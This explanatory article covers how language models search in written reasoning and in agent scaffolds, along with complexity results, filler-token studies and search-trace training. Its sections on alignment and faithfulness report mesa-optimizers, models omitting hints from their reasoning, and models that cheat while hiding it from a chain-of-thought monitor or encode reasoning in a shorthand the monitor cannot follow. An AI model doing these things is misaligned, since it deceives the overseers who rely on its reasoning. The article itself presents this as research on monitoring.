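# Search written out in text: chain of thought, agent scaffolds such as AgentGPT, and how well they solve problems

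## What it means for a language model to search in its output

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model can search for a solution to a problem by writing down several candidates, commenting on each, dropping the bad ones and settling on one. A programmer can also write software that calls the model repeatedly and keeps track of the candidates. Both are forms of *externalised search*, in which the candidates, judgements and choices are recorded in written text or in the memory of an outside program. *Internal search* would run inside the network and leave no written steps.

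Users were the first to get language models to write out their reasoning. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a bibliography on Gwern's website, lists forum posts from 2020 in which people had fictional characters in GPT-3 talk through arithmetic. Papers on "scratchpads" followed in 2021 and on chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. In 2023 came programs such as AutoGPT and AgentGPT, which ran a model in a loop to pursue a goal on its own. People have argued ever since about how well these methods solve problems, partly because they are unclear about what a search is and where it takes place.

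### One token at a time

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. One run of the network from input to output is a *forward pass*. It takes in the text so far, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, and gives each token xₜ in the model's vocabulary a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) of coming next. The surrounding software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw. It then adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

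Each token is therefore the output of one pass and part of the input to later passes. Once a model has written that the train costs 90 euros, later passes can use that price without working it out again, so the output serves as working memory. But in ordinary generation the model cannot delete what it has written, so a mistake stays in the input even if later text corrects it. The model also has a *context window*, the most text it can take into account at once. If a travel plan drops out of the window, the model can no longer use it unless something outside the model puts it back.

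### The parts of a search

Suppose someone has to get from Lisbon to a wedding in Vienna and has ten possible travel plans. They could follow a rule of thumb, such as taking the direct flight for long distances, and pick one plan without considering the others.

A search generates candidates, evaluates them and selects one. When a plan has stages, the search can also return to an earlier state after an approach fails, which is called *backtracking*. For example, if the cheap flight to Munich lands after the last train to Vienna has left, the planner goes back to the choice of flight and tries another.

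*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes the textbook cases in much the same way, as generating candidates, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to narrow the options. It also proposes a way to measure the narrowing. A process that finds one solution among 2ᴺ candidates does N bits of optimisation. Choosing one of ten travel plans is therefore log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the trip involves three separate choices (outbound journey, hotel, return) with ten options each, there are 1,000 combinations, and choosing one is about 10 bits. A planner who checks every combination has a hundred times as much work as one who checks ten plans.

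People rarely check every combination. Someone travelling to a wedding that starts at noon on Friday can rule out each outbound journey that arrives too late, along with the hundred combinations that include it. NicholasKees and janus think that humans do much of their searching over constraints like this one. They also use travel as their example, since almost any long trip requires booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. The essay *What's General-Purpose Search* began from the discovery that people arguing about search meant very different things by it. Many had in mind "babble and prune", which is only one method of search, where one generates many options and discards most of them.

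The line between search and rules of thumb is also blurry. *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* points out that in tic-tac-toe, a fixed set of rules plays perfectly and search adds nothing. As the task gets more complicated, search tends to work better unless it takes too much computation, and in practice the best approach uses rules of thumb to judge the intermediate positions and search to find ways to reach them. In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Hudson (2024) tried to write a definition that would cover every variant, and arrived at roughly a process that generates sets of options (actions, outcomes or points in between), keeps producing new sets from the old ones, and ends by choosing an action. Hudson judged this definition correct but too broad to help someone examining a neural network, and proposed looking for smaller steps instead, such as scoring or modifying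 an option. The problem is milder for search in text, because a reader can look for candidates, judgements and returns on the page.

### Three places for the same search

Suppose a user pastes in the same ten travel plans, labelled A to J, asks the model for a single letter, and gets "F". Any comparison of the plans would have taken place inside the network, in the *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. But the network may equally have applied a rule of thumb about direct flights, and the user can't tell which it did from the letter alone.

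When the model writes before it answers, it can note that A costs 240 euros and arrives on Thursday, that B is cheaper but arrives on Friday at three, that C looked good until the 25-minute connection, and so on until it chooses. This is search in a chain of thought. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a small example adapted from real model responses. The riddle asks for something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model answering directly offers a sugar cube and then bends each line of the riddle to fit. A *reasoning model*, one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and picks the coffee bean. Its text contains all the parts of a search (candidates, judging and selection), but the judging is poor. The model counts it in favour of the pencil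 and the candle that height and drowning have little to do with either, and then prefers the coffee bean mostly because of the word "morning".

The third place is a *scaffold* (many people call it a harness), the program around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and feeds back the results. For the wedding trip, a scaffold might call the model ten times to get ten plans, call it again to score each plan, and sort the scores with ordinary code. It could also fetch the real fares from an airline's website, in which case the judge, or *verifier*, need not be the model. To backtrack, the program can restart from a saved copy of the text as it stood before the Munich flight. This keeps the dead end out of the model's input, whereas in a chain of thought it normally stays there.

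An *agent* is a model and scaffold that together choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. For example, an agent that arranges travel would buy the ticket itself. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent acts with little or no human oversight.

An agent's results depend on both the model and its scaffold, though it is easy to credit them to the model alone. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) distinguishes the underlying model from general scaffolding, such as a file system and context management, and from scaffolding made for one family of tasks. With the rest of the setup held fixed, adding one short instruction that encouraged the agent to stop and report difficulties raised mean scores on two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze. On a third, Terminal-Bench, the differences were small and in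 no consistent direction. Since a short instruction can change an agent's score, a low score is weak evidence about the underlying model.

*Satori* (2025) describes the common arrangement in which one model produces many samples and a second model judges them, and asks whether researchers could "internalize" the search. Here "internalize" means moving the search into the written chain of a single model. The term can mislead, because the steps remain in text and the search is therefore still externalised by the definitions above.

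### Why alignment researchers asked where search happens

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, got its interest in internal search from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Behaviour alone does not settle whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself does no searching. Similarly, a trained network may work well only because the training process searched for a good network. Or it may also run a search of its own, in which case the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*.

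The objective of that second search is a worry because no programmer wrote it down. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. Training rewards the agent for reaching doors, but it would have earned the same reward for reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

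If a model ranks the ten travel plans by the commission an airline pays, anyone who reads its chain of thought can notice if the ranking is written there, but if it happens in the activations, the user sees only the answer, "F". Externalised search therefore looks safer to many researchers, provided the text reflects the computation behind the answer, which nobody can take for granted. The difficulty of seeing internal search also explains why NicholasKees and janus, and Hudson, wanted to find it inside networks. Researchers who located it might be able to identify its goal or replace that goal with another. Hudson thought a firm negative result would be useful too, because a network that does not search would probably generalise less well and be less likely to deceive.

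Researchers can partly inspect a model's activations, but nobody can read them like text. One common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from the activations. NicholasKees and janus give the example of probes that predict "king safety" from the activations of the chess program AlphaZero. Such a probe may instead be detecting the number of pieces left on the board, which tends to correlate with king safety, and there is no obvious way to tell.

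Both posts left open whether ordinary language models search internally at all. One argument that they do is that training tends to favour compact solutions, and a program that looks ahead in chess can be much shorter than a book of memorised openings. (*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes that this makes training favour inner search.) The argument against is based on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Within one forward pass, information only moves up through a fixed stack of layers, which limits the number of sequential steps. A layer also cannot pass its result back to itself, so a network that needs to score options several times in a row must learn several separate copies of the scoring routine. NicholasKees and janus allowed that transformers might be just a giant bag of heuristics.

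Later evidence from an unusual kind of model gives good reason to think that search without words is possible. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a transformer that reasons in its hidden states instead of in words. They gave it multiple-choice questions and decoded the probability it assigned to each answer at every step. The model first spread probability over several answers, then concentrated it on one, and then either stayed with that answer or moved away from it. It backtracked in 32% of instances, and doing so improved its accuracy. This is weaker evidence about standard models, which write out their intermediate steps, and a change in the leading answer does not by itself show what process caused it.

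### Where the claim comes from

In the discussion under Hudson's post, a commenter objected that language models could already search in two ways. One was by choosing each next token from the whole vocabulary. Someone replied that the network produces a probability distribution, which doesn't require search. That seems right. A forward pass does score every token, but it scores them on how likely they are to come next, and a likely token can still be part of a bad travel plan.

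The commenter's other example has held up better. In it, a model lists ten options, rates them all by some criterion, and selects the best. The commenter wrote that models could do this reliably, and that if general AI arrived within a few years, this search across tokens would very likely be what enabled it, rather than some search hidden inside the network. The commenter also conceded that AutoGPT and similar tools did not yet really work. The person who replied agreed that search through scaffolding was possible and would be much easier to identify, but added that its power would be hard to judge without understanding the model's internals. That is fair, because every proposal and rating in such a search comes from forward passes that nobody can read.

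The comment contains a forecast about the route to general AI and a verdict on some existing software, and both can be true. Few people at the time would have disagreed with the verdict. *On AutoGPT*, written when the tools were new, called their interfaces terrible, noted that many basic components did not exist yet, and predicted rapid improvement even without better models.

The comment was made no earlier than February 2024, when Hudson published the post, but it was about software from 2023. AutoGPT and AgentGPT ran general-purpose chat models in a loop, and developers had not trained those models to plan, check and recover over long runs of that kind. Training has changed a good deal since then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the initial phase and from extra computation at the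 time of use. The failures of 2023 are therefore evidence about those models in those loops, and results from models trained to reason and act over many steps have to be weighed separately.

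## Why written steps let a model compute more, and whether the text does the work

Training can change what a language model writes, but not its number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute in one forward pass. A transformer keeps a separate column of activations for each token. In each layer, a column can read only what it and the earlier columns held one layer below. Information therefore travels at most L steps in a network of L layers, as He, Fan and colleagues point out in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026). A longer prompt adds more columns in parallel, but it doesn't add steps.

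Writing out steps lets a model do more sequential computation than its L layers allow in one pass, because each written token is fed back in as input and the information it records can go through all L layers again. With T written tokens, a model can do up to T passes in sequence. Backtracking needs such a sequence because a planner must check where an option leads before it has a reason to abandon it.

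### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose a prompt contains a table of eight entries, and each entry holds the number of another entry.

| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to | 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

The task is to start at entry 1 and follow the pointers five times. Entry 1 points to 5, entry 5 points to 3, and a model that writes one hop per line produces 5, 3, 6, 4, 2, so the answer is 2. For each line, the model only has to read the last number it wrote, find that entry in the table and copy what it holds, so the five-hundredth hop would be no harder than the first.

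In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for an idealised language model. Wherever the text is cut in two, only a fixed number of bits of summary and a fixed number of individual tokens can cross the cut during one pass. With written steps, the model can follow k hops by writing k tokens, and each pass needs to look up just one earlier token. Without written steps, no such model can solve the problem in general if the number of hops keeps growing with the table.

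A network that can't write needs far fewer than one layer per hop. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a construction for a closely related task that makes k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so 11 layers are enough for 1,000 hops. The construction saves layers by working on every entry at once. If one layer finds where two hops lead from each entry (from 1 to 3, from 5 to 6 and so on), the next can join those double hops into hops of four, and the next into hops of eight. The paper also shows, assuming an unproven conjecture, that the depth must grow with log k unless the network becomes very wide. A fixed network can therefore follow a long chain in one pass, but only up to a limit, while a written chain can continue until the context window is full.

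### What the theorems establish

Theorists describe what a model can compute in a single pass using a class of problems called TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input and a gate may take a majority vote over many inputs. Earlier work had shown that transformers without written steps can solve only problems in this class. Most theorists believe that tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles lies outside it, though nobody has proved this.

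Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of steps the model may write before it answers. Their main result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps on an input of length n. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in time proportional to t(n). SPACE limits the machine's memory instead of its time. A Turing machine can solve every problem in CoT(t(n)) in time of about t(n)² + n², ignoring logarithmic factors.

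The left half of the formula holds because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The machine moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The model can't erase its own text, so it has to reconstruct the current state of the tape from a record of changes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines the usual method, in which the network adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position on the tape. It can then look up the symbol at that position.

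The number of steps turns out to matter a great deal.

| Written steps allowed | Roughly, for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 | At most, problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| Linear | 1,000 | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, including the five cups |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also, whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
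| Any polynomial | Depends on the polynomial | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. They also doubt that running a large model a polynomial number of times is practical.

These results assume that the network's numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The positive results also assume that each attention head (the part of a layer that reads from other positions) spreads its attention evenly over the positions it selects, and that the network uses a slightly unusual form of normalisation. The claims that a transformer cannot do something without enough steps mostly rest on conjectures such as the one about the cups.

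Other researchers reached similar conclusions. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues had shown earlier in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. Then a transformer without written steps can't even compute everything in TC⁰, but with T steps it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. One can think of each step as writing down the output of one gate. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks that theorists believe to be serial, including combining permutations and repeated squaring. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out steps, but without them the networks needed a great many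 layers or failed.

Exhaustive search still takes a lot of computation, even with written steps. Many planning and scheduling problems are NP-hard, so no chain of polynomial length can solve every case of one unless P = NP, which few people expect. Ten options at each of twenty stages make 10²⁰ combinations, so a model that searches in text has to rule out most of them without writing them down.

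### How long the chain has to be

Every written token takes time and costs money, so developers want short chains. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some problems there is a limit to how short a chain can be. The paper studies transformers in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. These transformers need a chain that grows at least in proportion to the input length to find the median of a list, compute the middle digit of a product, or tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. The bounds apply to the worst case, and researchers don't yet know whether a more realistic kind of attention would allow much shorter chains that a model could also learn.

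Tomlinson and colleagues proved linear bounds for three tasks in their own idealised model, then tested commercial models on the same tasks. The tasks were to decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, whether some pair of numbers in a list matches the last one, and whether a path connects two points in a graph. Without reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew to about 100 items. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with the input. Visible reasoning limited to 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On the matching and path problems, 200 words were nearly always enough, which suggests that the model's own reasoning was longer than necessary.

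### A solution that exists may never be learned

A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of ones. A transformer can in theory compute parity in a single pass, but training fails to teach it for long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to parity's sensitivity. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, and weights that represent such a function stop working after small changes.

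Writing the running parity after each bit removes the difficulty, because each step then depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers this way on strings of up to 500 bits, and it worked. It also worked when the chain included only every second or third result, but failed when the chain included fewer than that. Written steps can therefore help even where a model could in theory do without them, because they break a function that is hard to learn into several easy ones.

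A model may not use a method it has learned. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to count the ones in a string step by step, it often declined or gave a wrong total without working through the steps. It seemed able to count when its hidden reasoning was on. A bad result from a written search may therefore come from a poor choice of method, even if the model could have carried out a better one.

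### Choosing the best item without writing

Alex Mallen tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on a very small search. Each candidate was a position and a shuffled list of digits, and its value was the digit at that position. Counting from zero, (2, [3, 2, 1]) has the value 1 and (1, [2, 3, 1]) has the value 3. The model had to pick the candidate with the highest value, an operation called an *argmax*, which requires scoring every candidate and comparing the scores.

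Mallen tried three settings. In one, the model explained its reasoning before answering. In another, it read the instructions, then the candidates, and had to reply with a single letter. It could still compute each candidate's value while reading it, leaving only the comparison for the end. The hardest setting put the candidates before the instructions. The model could hardly compute the values before reading the instructions, so it had to do the whole search from memory while processing the last few tokens.

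Both models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning. Without writing, GPT-3.5-turbo could not do the search in either setting. GPT-4-turbo managed it to some extent when the instructions came first, but not from memory. A commenter had been asking GPT-3.5-turbo to apply a permutation repeatedly without writing, which is much like the pointer task. They also got better results after moving the instructions to the front.

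The experiment took a day, covered one artificial task and used prompts that Mallen had barely tuned. The hardest setting is also weaker evidence about search than it first appears, because the models had trouble computing even one value from memory and so may have failed before there was anything to compare. Oddly, GPT-4-turbo was worse at computing these values than GPT-3.5-turbo. The gap between written and silent search is more convincing, and the fixed depth of a pass gives a reason to expect it.

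### How much newer models do in their heads

Models have since become much better at answering without written steps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) collected 907 fairly easy problems from school mathematics competitions and had models give the numerical answer immediately. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, solved 9.7% of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2%. On randomly generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, GPT-4 scored 10.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2%.

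For example, Opus 4.5 immediately gave the correct number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105). But it gave the wrong number of three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, where the obvious method is to check each candidate. Both answers came from a version of the test that repeated the question five times in the prompt. Two problems are weak evidence, and some of the test problems had probably appeared in the training data in some form. Greenblatt checked for memorisation by comparing accuracy with estimated difficulty, and found that accuracy was lower on harder problems, as one would expect if the model was working them out.

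When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, its score on the competition problems rose to 90.6%. Both scores are compatible with the theorems, which describe what happens as problems grow. A large network may have enough layers to solve many problems the size of those in a school competition. Mallen's results therefore no longer describe what models can do silently, but writing still improves their performance.

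### Dots instead of words

Extra tokens may help simply because they give the network more room to compute, whatever the tokens are. Researchers test this by replacing the reasoning with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that early results were mostly negative. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that filler did not help commercial models. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers could learn to use dots, which worked as well as a chain of thought on certain tasks. But the networks learned this only from specially designed training examples, on tasks whose parts can be computed in parallel.

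More recent models can benefit from filler without being trained to use it. Greenblatt found that counting to 300 before answering raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems from 45% to 51%, and repeating the question several times helped about as much. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to show a measurable benefit. The effect isn't reliable, though: on the generated arithmetic, repeating the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 68%, while filler lowered it to 32%.

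Brauer and colleagues studied what happens inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, adding filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61%. They also asked for the sum of two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and decoded the activations at the dots. The first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum formed in the late layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the activations usually still contained both numbers but not the sum.

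To check that the model was using these values, they copied the activations stored at the dots in one problem into a second problem. On questions that added a number to one fact, this raised the first problem's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of next tokens for the second problem. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Dots still can't replace written steps in general. A dot carries no result back to the first layer, so it adds parallel computation without adding depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes the gain as parallel width, and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a polynomial amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The activations that Brauer and colleagues decoded are consistent with this. With dots, the intermediate values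 formed in order from lower layers to higher ones, as they did in a single pass without filler. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the point in the text where the model wrote it.

### Text that the answer depends on

A chain of thought can contain the right steps without the answer depending on them. One way to test this is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. In the pointer example, suppose someone replaces the third number, 6, with 1 and lets the model continue. If the model is following its own text, it will write 5 and then 3, and answer 3 instead of 2. If it still answers 2, it got the answer some other way.

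In the first of several tests, He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements, and had them write the arrangement after every shuffle. The networks solved it at every length tested, up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased the finished chain and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. They also proved that if a fixed number of passes can't solve a task, no transformer, however it was trained, can solve it after its chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content.

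On ordinary mathematics problems, nobody knows how much a single pass could achieve, so the results are harder to interpret. When He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Putting the sentences in a random order did not reduce accuracy, but scrambling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. When they kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

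The order of the reasoning may have mattered a great deal while the model was writing, when each step had to build on earlier ones. The researchers shuffled the sentences only after the model had finished, when the result was already in the text and one pass could find it, so their experiment doesn't show that order is unimportant.

Some of the benefit also appears to come from the form of the text. Li and colleagues note that worked examples in a prompt can help a model even when their reasoning is wrong. The model may learn from the examples to write out steps, and then write better ones itself. Wrong steps in the model's own chain are different, because an error there can carry through to the answer.

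### Text that leaves out the reason

A chain can also be *unfaithful*, meaning that it doesn't reflect what led to the answer. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested this by putting hints about the answer into prompts. When reasoning models relied on a hint, they often didn't mention it. Brauer and colleagues summarise the rates of disclosure as often below 20%, though much higher in some settings. Turpin and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in models that were not trained to reason at length. Those models gave plausible explanations that left out a bias the researchers had planted in the prompt.

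These results are consistent with the experiments with erased chains. A model can copy an answer from a hint in the prompt in one pass, without using the reasoning it writes, but it has no such shortcut when it must track 128 shuffles. The written reasoning is most likely to have no effect on the answer when the task is easy enough for the model to do in one pass, and this will be true of more tasks as models become able to do more in a single pass.

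That is a problem for supervising models by reading what they write. Researchers call a reader's ability to detect what a model is doing from its reasoning *monitorability*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, Baker and colleagues found that strong training pressure against a monitor that reads the chain of thought can produce models that still cheat on their tasks but no longer reveal it in the chain of thought.

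An answer can depend on a chain of thought that people can't read. The theorems of He and colleagues require only that later passes can use the text, so a model could in principle record its search in a private shorthand. There is some evidence that this is hard to do unnoticed. Emmons and colleagues argue that when a task requires a chain of thought, models struggle to evade a monitor without substantial help. If they are right, a reader has a better chance of following a long search for a travel plan than of learning why a model preferred plan F when it could have chosen without writing out steps.

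## Carrying out a search inside one chain of thought

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. Each step replaces two numbers with their result, so the game takes three steps. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), a paper about searches run by an outside program, uses 4, 9, 10 and 13 as an example. A model searching for the answer in its own text might write the left-hand column of this table.

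| What the model writes | What it records |
|---|---|
| Left: 4, 9, 10, 13. Target: 24. | The current state and the goal |
| Could try 4 + 9 = 13, 13 − 9 = 4 or 10 − 4 = 6. | The options |
| 13 − 9 looks good, because 4 divides 24. | A judgement and a choice |
| 13 − 9 = 4. Left: 4, 4, 10. | The new state |
| 4 + 4 = 8. Left: 8, 10. | Another choice and its result |
| 8 + 10 = 18, 10 − 8 = 2, 8 × 10 = 80, and dividing doesn't help. | A judgement: this is a dead end |
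| Back to 4, 4, 10. | The state returned to |
| 10 − 4 = 6. Left: 4, 6. | A new choice from that state |
| 4 × 6 = 24. Done. | A check against the goal |

The line that returns to 4, 4, 10 matters because the model can't erase the dead end. Just before that line, the most recent numbers in the text are 8, 10 and the results of combining them. If the model wrote only "that didn't work", later passes would have to find the right state among all the earlier ones. Repeating 4, 4, 10 takes a few tokens and makes the next step about as easy as one hop in the pointer table.

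A text like this, which records a whole search including dead ends and backtracking, is called a *search trace*. An ordinary chain of thought often isn't a search trace. In *Tree of Thoughts*, each example in the chain-of-thought prompt contained just three equations, all correct. The model solved 4.0% of the puzzles with that prompt, compared with 7.3% when it gave the answer directly. In around 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts, the first step made it impossible to reach 24. For example, starting with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't be combined to make 24. A model given only examples of three correct steps in a row will probably continue anyway.

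### How long the full search would be

The first step has six possible pairs of numbers. There are six ways to combine each pair, because order matters in subtraction and division, so there are 36 possible first moves. Three numbers then remain, which allow 18 second moves, and the last two numbers allow 6 third moves. That makes 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete paths. Some are duplicates. For example, subtracting 4 from 10 and then 9 from 13 leads to the same solution as doing the subtractions in the reverse order.

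A model that wrote every move on its own line would need 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,572 lines, or about 69,000 tokens at an assumed 15 tokens a line. The first version of GPT-4 had a context window of 8,192 tokens, enough for about 12% of the tree. If the model started with the bad move 4 + 9 = 13, writing out all 126 moves below it would take about 1,900 tokens. Four such mistakes would nearly fill the window.

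*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) shortens the search for four numbers to 1,152 paths by allowing four operations per pair instead of six. Many newer models also have room for 69,000 tokens. But a fifth number multiplies the 3,888 paths by 60, and the full trace would take about 4 million tokens. A written search therefore needs good guesses about where to look, and most of the work on these puzzles has tried to get models to make them.

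### Putting a search in the prompt

The easiest approach is to show the model an example of a search. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts whose worked examples include the wrong turns. Most of the examples follow a *depth-first search*, which pursues one line to its end before trying the next. In one example, the goal is to make 24 from 8, 6, 4 and 4, and the search tries several first operations. After 8 − 6 = 2, it combines the remaining 4, 4 and 2 in various ways and lists what each leftover pair can make. It stops when 4 + 2 = 6 leaves 6 and 4, which multiply to 24.

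The paper illustrates the difference with 11, 10, 5 and 1. Given an ordinary chain-of-thought example, the model ends with ((11 − 10) × 1) × 5 − 1 = 24, though the left side equals 4. Given the search example, it starts with 11 − 1, later tries 11 + 1 = 12, and finds that 12 × 10 ÷ 5 = 24.

This format is compact because it lists the results for the last two numbers on a single line, so the full tree would take 684 lines instead of 4,572. The prompt also needs no separate instructions for scoring a state. The researchers wrote down their own searches as examples, and they observed that when the examples favoured promising moves, the model did too. They report that the method beat the other single-prompt methods they tried, as well as *Tree of Thoughts*, while using far fewer tokens. They also found that the model could search more efficiently than the algorithm it was imitating, which they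 attribute to something like intuition.

Keeping everything in one text helps a model list options because those already listed remain in its input. But the earlier text can also make errors more likely. Sel and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, easy sums such as 11 − 2 after a series of correct sums that all came to 10. The more of these sums came first, the less likely the model was to get the new one right. A long search trace is full of near-repetitions, so even correct earlier steps could mislead a model.

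Results from prompting are less encouraging in research on planning. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on arranging blocks. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on a table and the model must list the moves that build a given stack. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems when given only the question, 5.0% when also told to think step by step, and 59.3% when shown worked examples of exactly this kind of problem.

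Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts help only when the examples closely match the problem, but their results are slightly more favorable than that. GPT-4 scored 51.3% with a prompt that gave a more general procedure, which takes every stack apart and then builds the new one. Claude 3 Opus scored higher with the general procedure (37.1%) than with the narrow examples (24.5%).

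The results on taller stacks are stronger evidence. The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, the test went up to 20, and accuracy fell steeply with height with every prompt. Yet the task hardly needs a search, since the model only has to find the next block in the list and put it on top. The models were failing to repeat a procedure that the prompt had spelled out, and any long search depends on repeating a procedure reliably.

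Stechly and colleagues also tried to find out why by having models simplify long bracketed expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. Only 118 different single steps can occur in such a problem. Every model they checked got all 118 right, but accuracy still fell as the expressions grew longer. Stechly and colleagues infer that the models had not learned the procedure from the examples, because arithmetic slips could not explain the failures. That seems plausible but not certain, because a model simplifying a long expression also has to find the innermost bracket and copy everything else correctly, which the 118 single steps don't test. All of these models also date from before developers began training models to reason at length.

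### Training on search traces

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, instead trained a model to search from the start. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. For example, one way to reach 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. They used four numbers because search traces for five could run to 60,000 tokens.

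The training data came from 12 simple search programs run on 500,000 problems. Some searched depth-first and others *breadth-first*, which means comparing all the options at one level before going deeper. The programs used rough estimates to choose where to search, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target. They often stopped too early, and only 57% of the traces reached a solution. Each trace spells out the current state, the moves tried, the returns to earlier states and the checks against the target. The estimates do not appear in the text, so the model had to learn its own way to estimate which states were promising.

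Gandhi and colleagues then trained two copies of a small, 250-million-parameter language model from scratch, one on the search traces and the other on clean solutions to all 500,000 problems. The search-trained model solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the other model, even though the search-trained model had seen far fewer correct solutions. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace, and its choices did not closely match any one of the 12 programs.

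Further training on the model's own successful searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short traces raised it by about 6. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of problems that had gone unsolved when the researchers made the dataset, and about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 programs could solve. The 4% is better evidence that the models had found methods of their own, though a program that tried every path would solve all of these puzzles.

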